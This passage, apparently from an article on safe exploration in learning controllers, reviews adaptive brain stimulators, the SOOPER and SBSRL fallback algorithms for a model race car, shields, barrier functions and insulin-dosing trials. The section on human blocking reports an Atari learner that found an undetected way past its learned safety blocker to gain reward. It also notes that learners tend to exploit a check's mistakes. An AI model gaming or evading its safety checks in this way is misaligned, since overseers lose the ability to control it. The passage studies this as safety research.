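SafeOpt and LoSBO also check every setting on a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three adjustable quantities. With 100 values for each quantity, three quantities give a million settings and five give ten billion. Fiedler and colleagues offer a second algorithm that keeps LoSBO's safety rule but needs no grid, and *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* describes another way to avoid a grid. Other researchers have extended the idea from individual settings to whole policies, as in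 the model race car in the next section.

### Adaptive brain stimulators

The methods above look for one good setting, but a patient with Parkinson's disease may need different settings during the day as medication takes effect and wears off. Conventional deep brain stimulation delivers the same pulses continuously. An adaptive stimulator records electrical activity around the electrode and changes the strength of the pulses in response. Most respond to beta activity, a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second that tends to be stronger when the patient is slow and stiff.

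The US Food and Drug Administration approved Medtronic's adaptive system in February 2025. That September, Medtronic's *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA)* (2025) announced the results of the main trial, ADAPT-PD. A second company, Newronika (2026), received European certification for the latest version of its system in July 2026.

These devices adjust stimulation by a rule that a clinician sets. In the dual-threshold mode of the Medtronic system, the device adjusts over minutes, raising the strength when beta activity is above an upper threshold and lowering it when the activity is below a lower one. The single-threshold mode reacts faster, to short bursts of beta activity. The clinician chooses the thresholds and the minimum and maximum strength. Like the MH-96 in the X-15, the device adapts without learning a policy. It doesn't revise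 its rule according to how well the patient is doing, and it never tries a strength to find out its effect.

Clinic staff do the learning instead, by choosing a signal, setting the thresholds, watching the patient and trying again. Koeglsperger and colleagues say the thresholds need periodic review because beta activity drifts. This trial and error also carries risks. While ADAPT-PD participants were trying out the adaptive modes, 13 of 45 had side effects from the stimulation, according to Medtronic, though none was serious.

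The benefits were modest on average and varied widely. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that participants gained about 1.4 hours a day in which they could move well without troublesome involuntary movements. Compared with continuous stimulation, 22 people did better and 13 did worse in dual-threshold mode, while 13 did better and 16 did worse in single-threshold mode. Of the 45 who entered the long-term phase, 44 kept using adaptive stimulation. The trial's main publication, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), describes an open-label study of people already stable on continuous stimulation. Participants therefore knew when they were getting the new treatment, which may have influenced their reports.

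### Harm inside the approved limits

A device that never explores can still do harm if it misreads the patient. In Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a patient who had long promoted the technology describes several weeks in which the device often failed to detect enough beta activity. Each time, it lowered the stimulation to the minimum the clinic had set, which was suitable for sleep but much too low for an active day. The patient's speech became more slurred, and the patient froze more often while walking and fell a few times. Patients can't adjust the adaptive mode themselves, so this patient went back to continuous stimulation.

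This is one person's account, but the fault resembles the MH-96's failure to detect an oscillation on the X-15. The stimulator treated its failure to detect a beta signal as a sign that the patient needed little help. The limits kept the strength within the approved range, but nobody had checked that every strength in the range was safe for every activity. SafeOpt would have the same problem if it tested settings on a resting patient and applied the results to walking.

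Koeglsperger and colleagues warn that heartbeats and body movements can contaminate the beta recording and wrongly trigger or suppress stimulation. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* reports on eight patients using the commercial dual-threshold system. Their overall well-being improved on average and six chose to keep using the system, but the clinicians had to deal with wrong adjustments caused by such contamination.

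Devices that tune themselves are still at the research stage. Fiedler and colleagues list automated deep brain stimulation among the uses of SafeOpt-type methods, but the approved systems don't work this way. In a four-person trial described by the Parkinson's Foundation, researchers built a personal algorithm from each participant's recordings, so the device did no learning. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson’s disease* moves towards automatic tuning by predicting how beta activity will change over months, also in four patients. One of these patients chose continuous stimulation because tremor returned when the adaptive device lowered the strength towards its minimum. A stimulator that rewrote its own thresholds would also have to satisfy the rules for devices that change after approval.

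## A model race car that hands over to a safe fallback

SafeOpt searches for one good setting, but a race car's driver must choose a new steering angle and throttle many times a second, and a choice that is harmless at low speed can be dangerous at high speed. Wendl and colleagues developed SOOPER, an algorithm that lets a learner drive only while a cautious fallback policy could still take over and keep the expected harm within a set limit. They tested it on a remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback policy takes a conservative route past the tyres. It comes from a simulator or recorded drives, and it must be safe before learning begins.

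### The handover rule

Hitting a tyre adds the car's kinetic energy to the cost, so a hard crash counts for more than a light touch. Leaving the arena also adds to the cost. As in other constrained learning, the expected total cost of an episode must stay within a budget. SOOPER repeats four steps throughout the drive.

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. SOOPER adds up the cost so far in this episode.
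3. It forecasts the further cost if the car takes the proposed action once and the fallback policy drives from then on.
4. If the sum is below the budget, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

The forecast is deliberately pessimistic. SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict how the car moves and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions disagree. Ideally it would calculate the cost under the worst model that the data still allow, but this is intractable, so it uses the average prediction and adds a penalty at each step equal to the uncertainty times a fixed weight.

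In an invented example, the budget is 10 and the car has already brushed a tyre at a cost of 3. The learner proposes to accelerate towards a gap between two tyres. The model predicts a further cost of 4 if the car does this and the fallback policy then takes over. The uncertainty along the predicted path adds up to 0.5 and its weight is 8, which adds another 4. The sum is 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, so the fallback policy takes over at once. Some episodes later, the car is in the same position with the same cost, but more data have reduced the uncertainty to 0.2. The sum is now 3 + 4 + 1.6 = 8.6, and the learner may accelerate. (The example leaves out discounting.)

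SOOPER needs to check only one action at a time. An action passes only if the fallback policy could take over right after it and still be expected to finish within the budget. If the next proposed action fails the check, the fallback policy takes over from a position the previous check already covered.

### Taking the risks inside a model

Between real drives, SOOPER trains the learner on simulated drives inside the learned model, where it can crash without damaging anything. If a simulated action would trigger a handover, the drive ends and the learner receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the fallback policy would have earned from there.

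Suppose the fallback policy would earn another 5 points from some position. If the learner can find a route that earns 9 without triggering a handover, it will learn to take it, but if every such route earns only 3, it will do better by letting the fallback take over. The learner can therefore use an ordinary reinforcement learning method, without the adjustable penalty that Lagrangian methods need.

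Wendl and colleagues also tried a version in which simulated drives continued after a handover. Its costs stayed high in two simulated tasks because the learner got no signal that its proposals were triggering handovers. With the normal version, handovers became rarer during training.

The learner also earns a bonus for going where the model is uncertain. Without this bonus, it could get stuck with a mediocre safe route, as SafeOpt could without its step for enlarging the safe set. Unlike StageOpt, SOOPER enlarges the safe set while it learns the task, so it needs no separate first stage. Wendl and colleagues prove a bound on the total reward SOOPER loses over N episodes compared with the best safe policy. The bound is proportional to Γ^(7/2) × √N, where Γ measures how much could be learned about the system from the data. It therefore guarantees that the average loss per episode shrinks to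 zero only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N, which is true of very smooth systems but not of all.

### What the safety theorem assumes

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of every episode stays within the budget throughout learning. It has four main assumptions.

- **A safe fallback policy.** Starting from the usual starting positions, it keeps the expected cost within the budget under every model that the initial knowledge allows.
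- **Known smoothness constants.** The designers know how sharply the car's motion, the reward and the cost can change with the state and action. They also know a bound on the complexity of the motion, measured by its RKHS norm.
- **Calibrated uncertainty.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the car's true behaviour lies within the model's confidence bounds for every state and action, in every episode.
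- **Gaussian noise.** Random disturbances are independent, follow a normal distribution and simply add to the car's next state.

Fiedler and colleagues found no realistic way to bound this same RKHS norm in their study of SafeOpt. It is also hard to know that the fallback policy is safe. If the real floor is more slippery than in any model the designers considered, the fallback policy may crash too, and the forecast will understate the danger.

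The practical version of SOOPER departs from the theorem in how it measures and weighs uncertainty. Neural networks trained on the same data can agree with each other and all be wrong, so their disagreement comes with no guarantee of calibration. The weight on uncertainty is also far smaller than the theorem would often require. The theorem's formula for it is

C × γ / (1 − γ) × (1 + √k) × β / σ

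where C is at least the highest possible cost of one step, γ is the discount factor, k is the number of state variables, β is the width of the confidence bounds in standard deviations, and σ is the size of the noise. With illustrative values of C = 1, γ = 0.99, k = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the weight is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add about 6 to the forecast at every step, although no step can really cost more than 1. With such a weight the learner would hardly ever drive.

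Wendl and colleagues instead treat the weight as an adjustable setting. In one simulated task, higher weights kept the cost within the limit more reliably, while lower ones led to more reward. The experiments are therefore evidence that the handover rule works with a sensible choice of weight, but they don't test the theorem.

The noise assumption seems to matter less. In simulation, the researchers added random errors of up to a quarter of the maximum command to every action. These errors were not Gaussian and weren't simply added to the next state, but SOOPER still kept the average cost within the limit on all the tasks.

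### The simulated tasks and the real car

The main simulated comparison used five tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart, making a humanoid robot walk and driving a race car. The researchers trained each fallback policy under altered physics, such as a pole of a different length, and learning then continued under the true physics. They compared SOOPER with three other algorithms that started from the same policies. CRPO and a primal-dual method are designed to meet the budget by the end of learning, but they don't guarantee it along the way. SAILR also hands over to a fallback policy, but its designers have to set the final reward for a handover manually.

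SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, and on each task it did at least about as well as any other algorithm that stayed within the budget. The comparisons with the budget use averages over 128 drives, so individual drives may have gone over.

Another simulated test showed the value of a fallback policy that can already do the task. A robot had to reach a goal half the usual size, and SOOPER used a fallback policy trained on the full-size goal. A handwritten fallback that braked also kept the robot within the limit, but the robot learned more slowly. A learner that started from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes with either fallback.

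The real car was harder to control because it took 60 actions a second and both its motors and its position-tracking system had delays. The fallback policy was trained in a physics simulator. The researchers repeated the training process five times. By the end, the car earned roughly twice the reward of the fallback policy, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout. They got a similar result with a fallback policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, though they needed the simulator-trained policy to collect those recordings.

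This is good evidence that the method can work on fast, imperfect hardware, but five training runs are too few to show that it is reliable. Even if all five had kept to the budget, the true rate of failed runs could be as high as 45%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The published results give only the average of the five runs and its standard error. The reward also doubled relative to a deliberately cautious policy, so the gain partly reflects how much room for improvement that policy left.

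### Checking a finite set of models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with SOOPER, argues that methods such as SOOPER can be too conservative and need careful tuning of the exploration bonus. Its algorithm, SBSRL, samples a finite number of possible models of the system and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is low enough in all of them. SBSRL makes this check before the drive, so there is no handover during the drive.

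Suppose the budget is 10, which SBSRL tightens to 9 because none of its models will be exactly right. Five sampled models predict that a policy will use 4, 5, 6, 7 and 12 units of it. The average is 6.8, so a check on the average would accept the policy, but SBSRL rejects it because the fifth prediction exceeds 9. SBSRL refits the models as data come in, and the policy may become acceptable.

SBSRL requires each policy to pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty, rather than adding a bonus for exploration. This requirement has no effect if the most rewarding policy is already informative enough. Learning is complete when no safe policy can meet it.

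The safety guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and it also assumes Gaussian noise, a known norm bound and at least one policy known to be safe. It works if at least one sampled model is close to the truth everywhere. The number of models sufficient to ensure this with probability 1 − δ is

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−k(B²/2 + φ)))

where k is the number of state variables, B is the bound on the norm, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With k = 4, B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 490,000 models. Raising B to 3 gives nearly 11 billion. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

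They also tested a neural-network version on a real race car, in three training runs that began with a policy learned from recorded drives. The car improved on that policy and stayed within the limit. A version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs during training, which supports checking each model separately.

### Other ways to veto an action

SOOPER and SBSRL both use a learned model to estimate danger. Other methods rely on written rules, a mathematical measure of danger or a person's judgement.

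| Method | What it needs in advance | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback policy (SOOPER) | A safe policy and reliable estimates of uncertainty | The fallback policy is less safe than people believed, or the model is confidently wrong |
| Sampled models (SBSRL) | A safe policy and a suitable range of possible models | No sampled model is close to the truth |
| Logical shield | A precise safety rule and a rough model of the system | The system does something the model rules out |
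| Learned barrier function | A definition of the unsafe states | It has too little data early on, and its guarantee weakens over long runs |
| Human blocker | A person who can recognise danger in time | A program trained to imitate the person misses an unfamiliar danger |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calculates a logical shield before learning starts. One example is a 100-litre hot water tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and out at 0 to 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The learner tries to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

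The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which an opponent chooses the flows. It finds every situation from which the controller can avoid breaking the rules whatever the opponent does, and the shield blocks any action that could lead to a situation not in that set. For example, the shield doesn't let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it at 93 could add 6 litres in three seconds, bringing the level to 99, but opening it at 94 could fill the tank to its limit. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until there are at least 4 litres.

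This calculation took less than a second, and the shield requires no information about how the learner works. In a simulated driving task, a learner with a shield never crashed and learned faster than one without, which was still crashing at the end of training. But the shield has to stay on after training because the learner may still propose unsafe actions that the shield has always corrected.

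If the real inflow can reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102, and the tank overflows. The proof doesn't cover this case because it counts any departure from the model as a win for the controller. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* generates the model automatically from a simulated grid world, but this relies on software that already contains the world's rules. The next section describes a shield for insulin doses, where no exact model exists.

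**Barrier functions.** A barrier function gives each state a number that is never negative. It is at most η at the start and at least ν in every unsafe state, and it rises by at most c per step on average. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

(η + cT) / ν

This holds because a quantity that is never negative and has a low average can only rarely be high. For example, with η = 1, ν = 100 and c = 0.01, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 1,000 steps is at most 11%. For 10,000 steps the formula gives 101%, which is too high to be useful, and a car that acts 60 times a second takes that many steps in less than three minutes. Only a barrier that doesn't rise on average gives a bound that stays the same however long the system runs.

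Designers usually need a good model of the system to find such a function. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learn one from the data the learner collects. When their algorithm detects a violation, it replaces the proposed action with the nearest one it predicts to be safe.

The barrier is least reliable at the start, when there is little data. Across seven simulated tasks, the number of violations during training ranged from 24, for balancing a pendulum, to 105,113, for a four-legged robot. The final policies committed no violations in tests on five of the seven tasks, but the guaranteed probability of safety ranged from 0.572 to 0.972. The method can therefore produce a safe policy in simulation, but training a real robot this way might destroy it.

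A person can sometimes recognise danger without being able to write down a rule for it. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch a learner play Atari games for about four and a half hours and block any action that would cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe in that game. They then trained a neural network to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking.

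In Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were simple, none occurred. In Road Runner, the network reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but didn't eliminate them. The learner could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level. An earlier version of the network blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another, which was to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the network didn't detect the danger. Correcting mistakes in the training labels took 20 minutes and cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

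The other methods in the table may share this weakness. A learner that gets more reward by getting past a check will tend to find the check's mistakes. SOOPER's learner could in principle find a fast route for which all the neural networks make the same wrong prediction.

Human blocking also takes a lot of time. Saunders and colleagues estimate the hours needed by multiplying the time per observation, the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and the number of attempts needed to train the network. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. A safer learner takes longer to supervise because it produces the dangerous examples the network needs less often. If the learner had attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, the same training would have taken about 110 days.

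The blocking must continue even after the learner has mastered the game. In Pong, the learner still attempted a catastrophe in about one episode in a hundred, apparently because later training overwrote what it had learned about the danger. The person must also have time to react, and the danger must be avoidable at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues put the minimum human response time at about a tenth of a second, and the race car would take six actions in that time.

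### Restarting after every episode

After each drive, the race car goes back to a starting position and SOOPER's cost count returns to zero. If the fallback policy had taken over, the learner regains control. A pacemaker or a power station can't be reset like this whenever something goes wrong.

If SOOPER ran continuously as a single episode, the first handover to the fallback policy would be permanent. Operators could return control to the learner every hour with a new budget, but the rule would allow a full budget of expected harm each hour. The theorem also requires each episode to begin in a state where the fallback policy is known to be safe, but a system in continuous use has to resume from whatever state it is in.

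Another problem is that discounting gives later crashes much less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 60 actions a second, a crash ten seconds from now counts only about 0.2% as much as a crash now. This may do little harm in a short drive, but most of the damage in a day of operation would hardly count toward a budget calculated this way.

Wendl and colleagues call learning from a single run without resets a crucial unsolved problem, and Vignola and colleagues say the same about their own method. The cooling plants needed no resets because conditions changed slowly and the old controller could run the plant indefinitely.

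*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) makes progress on part of the problem with a method that chooses only experiments likely to be safe and to return the system to where it started. This resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that a learner be able to return, and it removes the need for a person to carry the car back. The method can't help with experiments from which the system can't return.

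*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) presents a method that learns how a system behaves from one continuous run while keeping it safe. It builds on model-predictive control, which Lazic and colleagues used for the Google server floor. Vignola and colleagues object that such methods need a lot of computation because they solve an optimisation problem at every step. A controller has 30 seconds to do this in a cooling plant but only about 17 milliseconds in the race car.

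*ReBound* (2026) uses a separate reset policy so that a real vehicle can continue learning after a collision. Many driving experiments end the run at a collision. The researchers found that this adds a hidden penalty for collisions, because the learner loses all the reward it could have earned later. Their method removes that penalty, and the vehicle learned to drive well without resets. The method helps a vehicle recover from collisions but doesn't prevent them, so it suits a small car that can back away from a wall and carry on.

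## Insulin dosing, from simulated patients to a randomised trial

A person with diabetes has to choose each insulin dose while earlier doses are still working, whereas the race car goes back to its starting position after every drive. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system has destroyed the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so people have to inject it or pump it under the skin for life. The right dose differs between people and changes over time, so insulin dosing is an obvious job for a learning controller. Researchers have trained many of these controllers on simulated patients. The systems that have adjusted doses for real patients over several months are far more cautious, and only one of four randomised trials of adaptive dosing advice found a benefit.

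### Why a second dose can do harm

The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Too much glucose damages blood vessels and nerves over years, while too little, called hypoglycaemia, can cause confusion, coma or death within hours. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard formula that reflects this difference. The risk at a glucose level G is 10 × f(G)², where

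f(G) = 1.509 × (ln(G)^1.084 − 5.381)

The risk is zero at about 112 mg/dL. It is about 22 at both 50 and 250 mg/dL, so a drop of 62 from the ideal level counts as much as a rise of 138.

Insulin injected under the skin works slowly. In an invented example, one unit lowers a person's glucose by 40 mg/dL in total. The effect starts after half an hour and is spread evenly over the next four hours. At noon the person's glucose is 200 and the target is 120, so the correct dose is 2 units. A learner gives this dose, measures no change after half an hour and gives the same dose again.

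| Time | Glucose (mg/dL) | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 200 | Gives 2 units |
| 12:30 | 200 | Sees no effect and gives 2 more |
| 13:00 | 190 | Waits |
| 14:30 | 130 | Waits |
| 15:00 | 110 | Waits |
| 16:00 | 70 | Waits |
| 17:00 | 40 | The person may be losing consciousness |

With only the first dose, glucose would have levelled off at 120. If the learner scores each dose by the glucose level two hours later, it will wrongly rate the second dose as excellent, because glucose at 14:30 is 130. Handing over to a fallback policy at 15:00 would not help if that policy could only stop giving insulin, because the insulin already given cannot be removed. The person has to eat something.

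Ordinary dose calculators prevent this mistake by keeping track of earlier doses. Avari, Leal and colleagues, in *Safety and feasibility of the PEPPER adaptive bolus advisor and safety system*, give the usual formula:

dose = carbohydrate / carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) / sensitivity − insulin on board

The carbohydrate ratio is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers, and the sensitivity is how far one unit lowers glucose. Insulin on board is the part of earlier doses that has not yet acted. A simple version assumes that it declines in a straight line. With an action time of four and a half hours, 1.78 of the first 2 units would remain after half an hour, so at 12:30 the calculator would have recommended 0.22 units, less than most insulin pens can deliver.

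The calculator's doses are only as accurate as its settings, which a learning system has to find. Exercise, stress, food and differences in how the skin absorbs insulin all change insulin's effect. If the person in the example becomes twice as sensitive to insulin after a long run, the "correct" 2 units will lower glucose from 200 to 40 without a second dose.

A learner can also reduce the danger by acting less often. In *GUIDE*, Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues (2026) limit their simulated adviser to one recommendation an hour, although glucose readings arrive every five minutes, reasoning that more frequent advice could lead to redundant or conflicting actions and to overtreatment. But a dose acts for much longer than an hour, so the adviser also needs a record of recent doses and meals.

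### Learning on virtual patients

Most researchers do the trial and error on virtual patients. The best-known simulator, UVA/Padova, uses differential equations to model the movement of food through the stomach and gut, insulin from the skin into the blood, and glucose between the blood and the tissues. Each virtual patient has different values for quantities such as insulin sensitivity. The US Food and Drug Administration has accepted the simulator for preclinical testing, but Khamesian and colleagues point out that its virtual patients don't show the full variety of real behaviour.

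Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, used this simulator for a controller that explores. For each dose, the controller estimates the reward and how uncertain that estimate is. It then draws a random value from each estimate and picks the dose with the highest draw, so it sometimes picks a dose whose reward is uncertain. A safety filter forecasts glucose for the next 30 minutes and reduces or rejects doses that look too risky, but it doesn't apply this forecast when glucose is high and rising.

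After 30 simulated days of learning, the virtual adults spent 83.75% of the next two weeks in the target range and 8.83% below 70 mg/dL. A standard PID controller did much worse, leaving them below 70 for 21.76% of the time. But doctors recommend spending less than 4% of the time below 70, and 8.83% is more than two hours a day. The published averages exclude the 30 days of learning, so they don't measure the harm from exploration. Liu and colleagues did no experiments on real patients because of the danger.

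### Policies that met their limits on one patient

A policy that is safe for one virtual patient may be unsafe for another. Kwon and colleagues measured this with eight safe-learning algorithms, including CPO and several Lagrangian methods. Their virtual patients were children, adolescents and adults who had either type 1 diabetes with a pump or type 2 with or without one. In type 2 diabetes, the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly.

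For each combination, the researchers trained a policy on a single virtual patient and tested it on nine others. The policy recommended mealtime insulin and food, while the background dose stayed fixed. It could observe glucose readings, recent insulin and meals, but not the patient's sensitivity. Training episodes lasted one simulated day, and tests lasted seven.

Averaged over the groups, seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in range more than 80% of the time and the risk index below 5 on the patients they had trained on. Kwon and colleagues give these thresholds as examples of safety requirements. On new patients, none of the seven met either requirement, and their time in range fell by between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points, or roughly two to three hours a day. With CPO, it fell from 87.3% to 76.7%. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time on both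 old and new patients.

Kwon and colleagues call this a structural limitation of enforcing constraints in training. That conclusion may be too strong, because each policy trained on only one patient. The team chose this setup to imitate a shortage of patient data, but a developer with a simulator could train on hundreds of virtual patients, which might make the gap much smaller. The experiment does show that a policy can stay within a limit on the patient it trained on and still break it on another.

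### A shield that forecasts glucose

To protect new patients, Kwon and colleagues added a shield that checks the policy's recommendations without retraining the policy. Unlike the shield for the hot water tank, this one can't rely on known limits to how the system behaves, so it uses a learned forecast.

The forecasting model contains several neural networks, each of which predicts a different possible course for glucose. Its forecast is a weighted sum of these predictions, using the weights that best fit the patient's recent data. Someone who responds strongly to insulin gets different weights from someone who responds weakly, and the networks don't have to change.

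What the shield does depends on the current glucose level.

| Glucose now | What the shield does |
|---|---|
| Below 60 mg/dL | Recommends fast carbohydrate, such as 15 grams, and blocks all insulin, whatever the forecast |
| 60 to 80 mg/dL | Leaves the decision to the policy |
| 80 mg/dL or above | Forecasts the result of each likely action and penalises those that would take glucose too low or too high |

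The first rule needs no model, so it still works if the forecast is wrong. Under the third rule, the shield combines each of the insulin doses to which the policy assigns the highest probability with every permitted meal size. It penalises a combination if the lowest forecast glucose value is under 80, which leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70. It applies a similar margin below the upper limit of 180.

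Kwon and colleagues switched the forecast off between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small errors there made the shield overreact and repeatedly recommend carbohydrate. But this is the range where a patient is closest to danger, and for a patient at 75 mg/dL, the shield relies on the same policy it is meant to correct.

Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the forecast period. If the shield allows only actions whose forecast stays above 70 + ε mg/dL, then any action it allows will keep glucose at 70 mg/dL or above for that period, also with probability at least 1 − α. A threshold of 80 mg/dL therefore allows for overestimates of up to 10 mg/dL.

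In the simulator, the forecast's typical (root mean square) error over two hours was 4.4, apparently in mg/dL, so a margin of 10 seems reasonable. Forecasts for real people are much less accurate. In the PEPPER trial, Avari and colleagues used a different forecasting method and measured a typical error of 29 mg/dL over only 30 minutes. If such errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the forecast will be too high by more than 10 mg/dL over a third of the time.

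The length of the forecast matters too. Kwon and colleagues tested the model up to two hours ahead. In the invented timeline, even a perfect two-hour forecast would have allowed the second dose, because glucose was still 130 at 14:30. By 14:00 the forecast would have included the approaching low, and the shield could have favoured eating, but the second dose would already have been given.

The guarantee also covers only actions that pass the check, and the policy can still choose a penalised action. Suppose the policy gives a risky dose a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%. If the shield subtracts 5 from the logarithm of the risky dose's probability, the policy still has about a 6% chance of choosing that dose.

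The shield improved time in range most for type 2 patients with pumps, by 14.15 points with PPO-Lag (a Lagrangian method) and 13.54 with CPO. For type 1 patients, the same algorithms gained 8.05 and 4.70 points. Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 points for type 1, but the eight results they list average about 4.5, because two of the algorithms did slightly worse with the shield. Among type 2 patients without pumps, time in range rose for every algorithm, but glucose became more variable with three of them.

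The shield did little to improve bad policies, since it chooses mainly among doses the policy already favours. A simpler shield with fixed rules sometimes worked better for those policies. For most others, the fixed rules did worse, often worse than no shield at all. They corrected high glucose too aggressively, caused low glucose, and then recommended food that raised it again.

All these patients were virtual. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong. Lamp works for Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors.

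### The McGill trial

The best evidence that a system can adjust insulin for real people and improve their glucose control comes from *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025), a study from McGill University in Montreal. The participants were 84 adults with type 1 diabetes who injected insulin several times a day. All had poor control at the start, with an HbA1c (a blood measure of average glucose over the previous two to three months) of at least 7.5%.

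The researchers randomly gave half the participants an app with an adaptive system that changed its dose settings once a week for 12 weeks. The other half got the same app with an ordinary calculator, whose settings changed only when the participants or their doctors adjusted them. Everyone wore a glucose sensor. Each week, the adaptive system took these steps.

1. It collected the past week's glucose readings, insulin doses and meals.
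2. It fitted a model of the person's glucose and insulin to these data, using the current settings as a starting assumption. This carried forward what it had learned in earlier weeks.
3. It estimated the background dose and mealtime settings that would have worked best in the past week.
4. It mixed this estimate with the current settings. The better the model explained the data, and the more certain the estimate, the further the settings moved.
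5. It made the recommendation less aggressive if glucose after meals had been running low.

For example, suppose someone takes 20 units of background insulin a day and the model's estimate of the best dose is 28. With a weight of 0.25 on the estimate, the next week's dose is 22. If the estimate stays at 28 and its weight rises to 0.5, the following doses are 25 and 26.5. (The numbers are invented.)

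The last of these doses would need a clinician's approval, because it is more than 30% above the original 20. The limit applied to the total change since the start or since the last approval, so small changes could not add up to a large one without review. Clinicians reviewed 50 such changes and approved all of them unaltered. This suggests that the system seldom proposed anything alarming, but it does not show whether the reviewers would have caught a dangerous proposal.

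Patients had to acknowledge new settings before the app used them, and they could reject any dose it calculated. They overrode 41 of the 504 weekly recommendations, or about 8%.

Average HbA1c fell from 8.6% to 8.1% with the adaptive system and from 8.6% to 8.5% without it. After adjustment for starting values, the difference was 0.40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.051 to 0.75, so the true benefit could be large or almost nothing. HbA1c rose by at least half a percentage point in 2% of the adaptive group and 21% of the control group, but the researchers chose this comparison after the trial.

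The sensor readings did not show a matching improvement, as the groups did not differ in how long their glucose was in range, too low or too high. Kobayati and colleagues suggest that the trial was too small to detect such differences in people whose glucose varies so much, and that the early sensors were inaccurate. Both explanations are plausible, but participants also knew which app they had, and the researchers had no sensor readings from before the trial for comparison. A second trial is needed to check the HbA1c result.

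By the last week, the system had raised both background and mealtime settings for 12 people, lowered both for 11, and moved them in opposite directions for the other 19. Total insulin use was similar in the two groups, so the benefit, if real, probably came from fitting the doses to each person rather than from raising everyone's dose.

Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia, which usually means an episode in which the person needs someone else's help. But 42 people over 12 weeks is less than ten years of use. By the rule of three, having no episodes in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to 31 per 100 patient-years. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reported 1.82 per 100 patient-years among people using automated pumps. The McGill trial was too small to rule out a rate many times higher than that.

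### Three trials that found no benefit

Two earlier systems, ABC4D and PEPPER, learned from individual meals using case-based reasoning. They stored each meal as a case, with its circumstances (such as exercise, alcohol or stress), the dose settings and the result. For a new meal, they looked up a similar case and used the same settings. If glucose then went outside the target, they revised those settings. A third system, InControl Advice, recalculated its settings every two weeks from a month of data.

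*Safety and efficacy of an adaptive bolus calculator for Type 1 diabetes* (2023) reports the ABC4D trial, and *Impact of a Novel Diabetes Support System on a Cohort of Individuals* (Bisio, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports the InControl trial. None of the differences in the table's last column is statistically significant.

| System | People | Average or median HbA1c at the start | Time in range, adaptive system against control |
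|---|---|---|---|
| ABC4D | 37 | 7.7% | Change of +0.1 points against +1.9 (daytime only) |
| PEPPER | 54 | 7.7% | 62.5% against 58.4% |
| InControl | 80 | 7.5% | Change of +4.4 points against +3.3 |
| McGill | 84 | 8.6% | No difference |

The table makes the McGill trial look less exceptional. It counts as a success because its main outcome was HbA1c. The other three trials used time in range, and the McGill trial showed no benefit on that measure either. But the choice of outcome doesn't fully explain the McGill trial's success, because PEPPER and InControl also measured HbA1c and found no difference between their groups.

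The McGill participants had more room to improve, which Kobayati and colleagues consider a likely reason for their result. *Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison of Zone Model Predictive* (2022) is consistent with this explanation. In that trial, software changed the carbohydrate ratios of people using an automated pump by a median of 45% over 13 weeks. Their time in range didn't improve significantly, but their glucose control was already very good.

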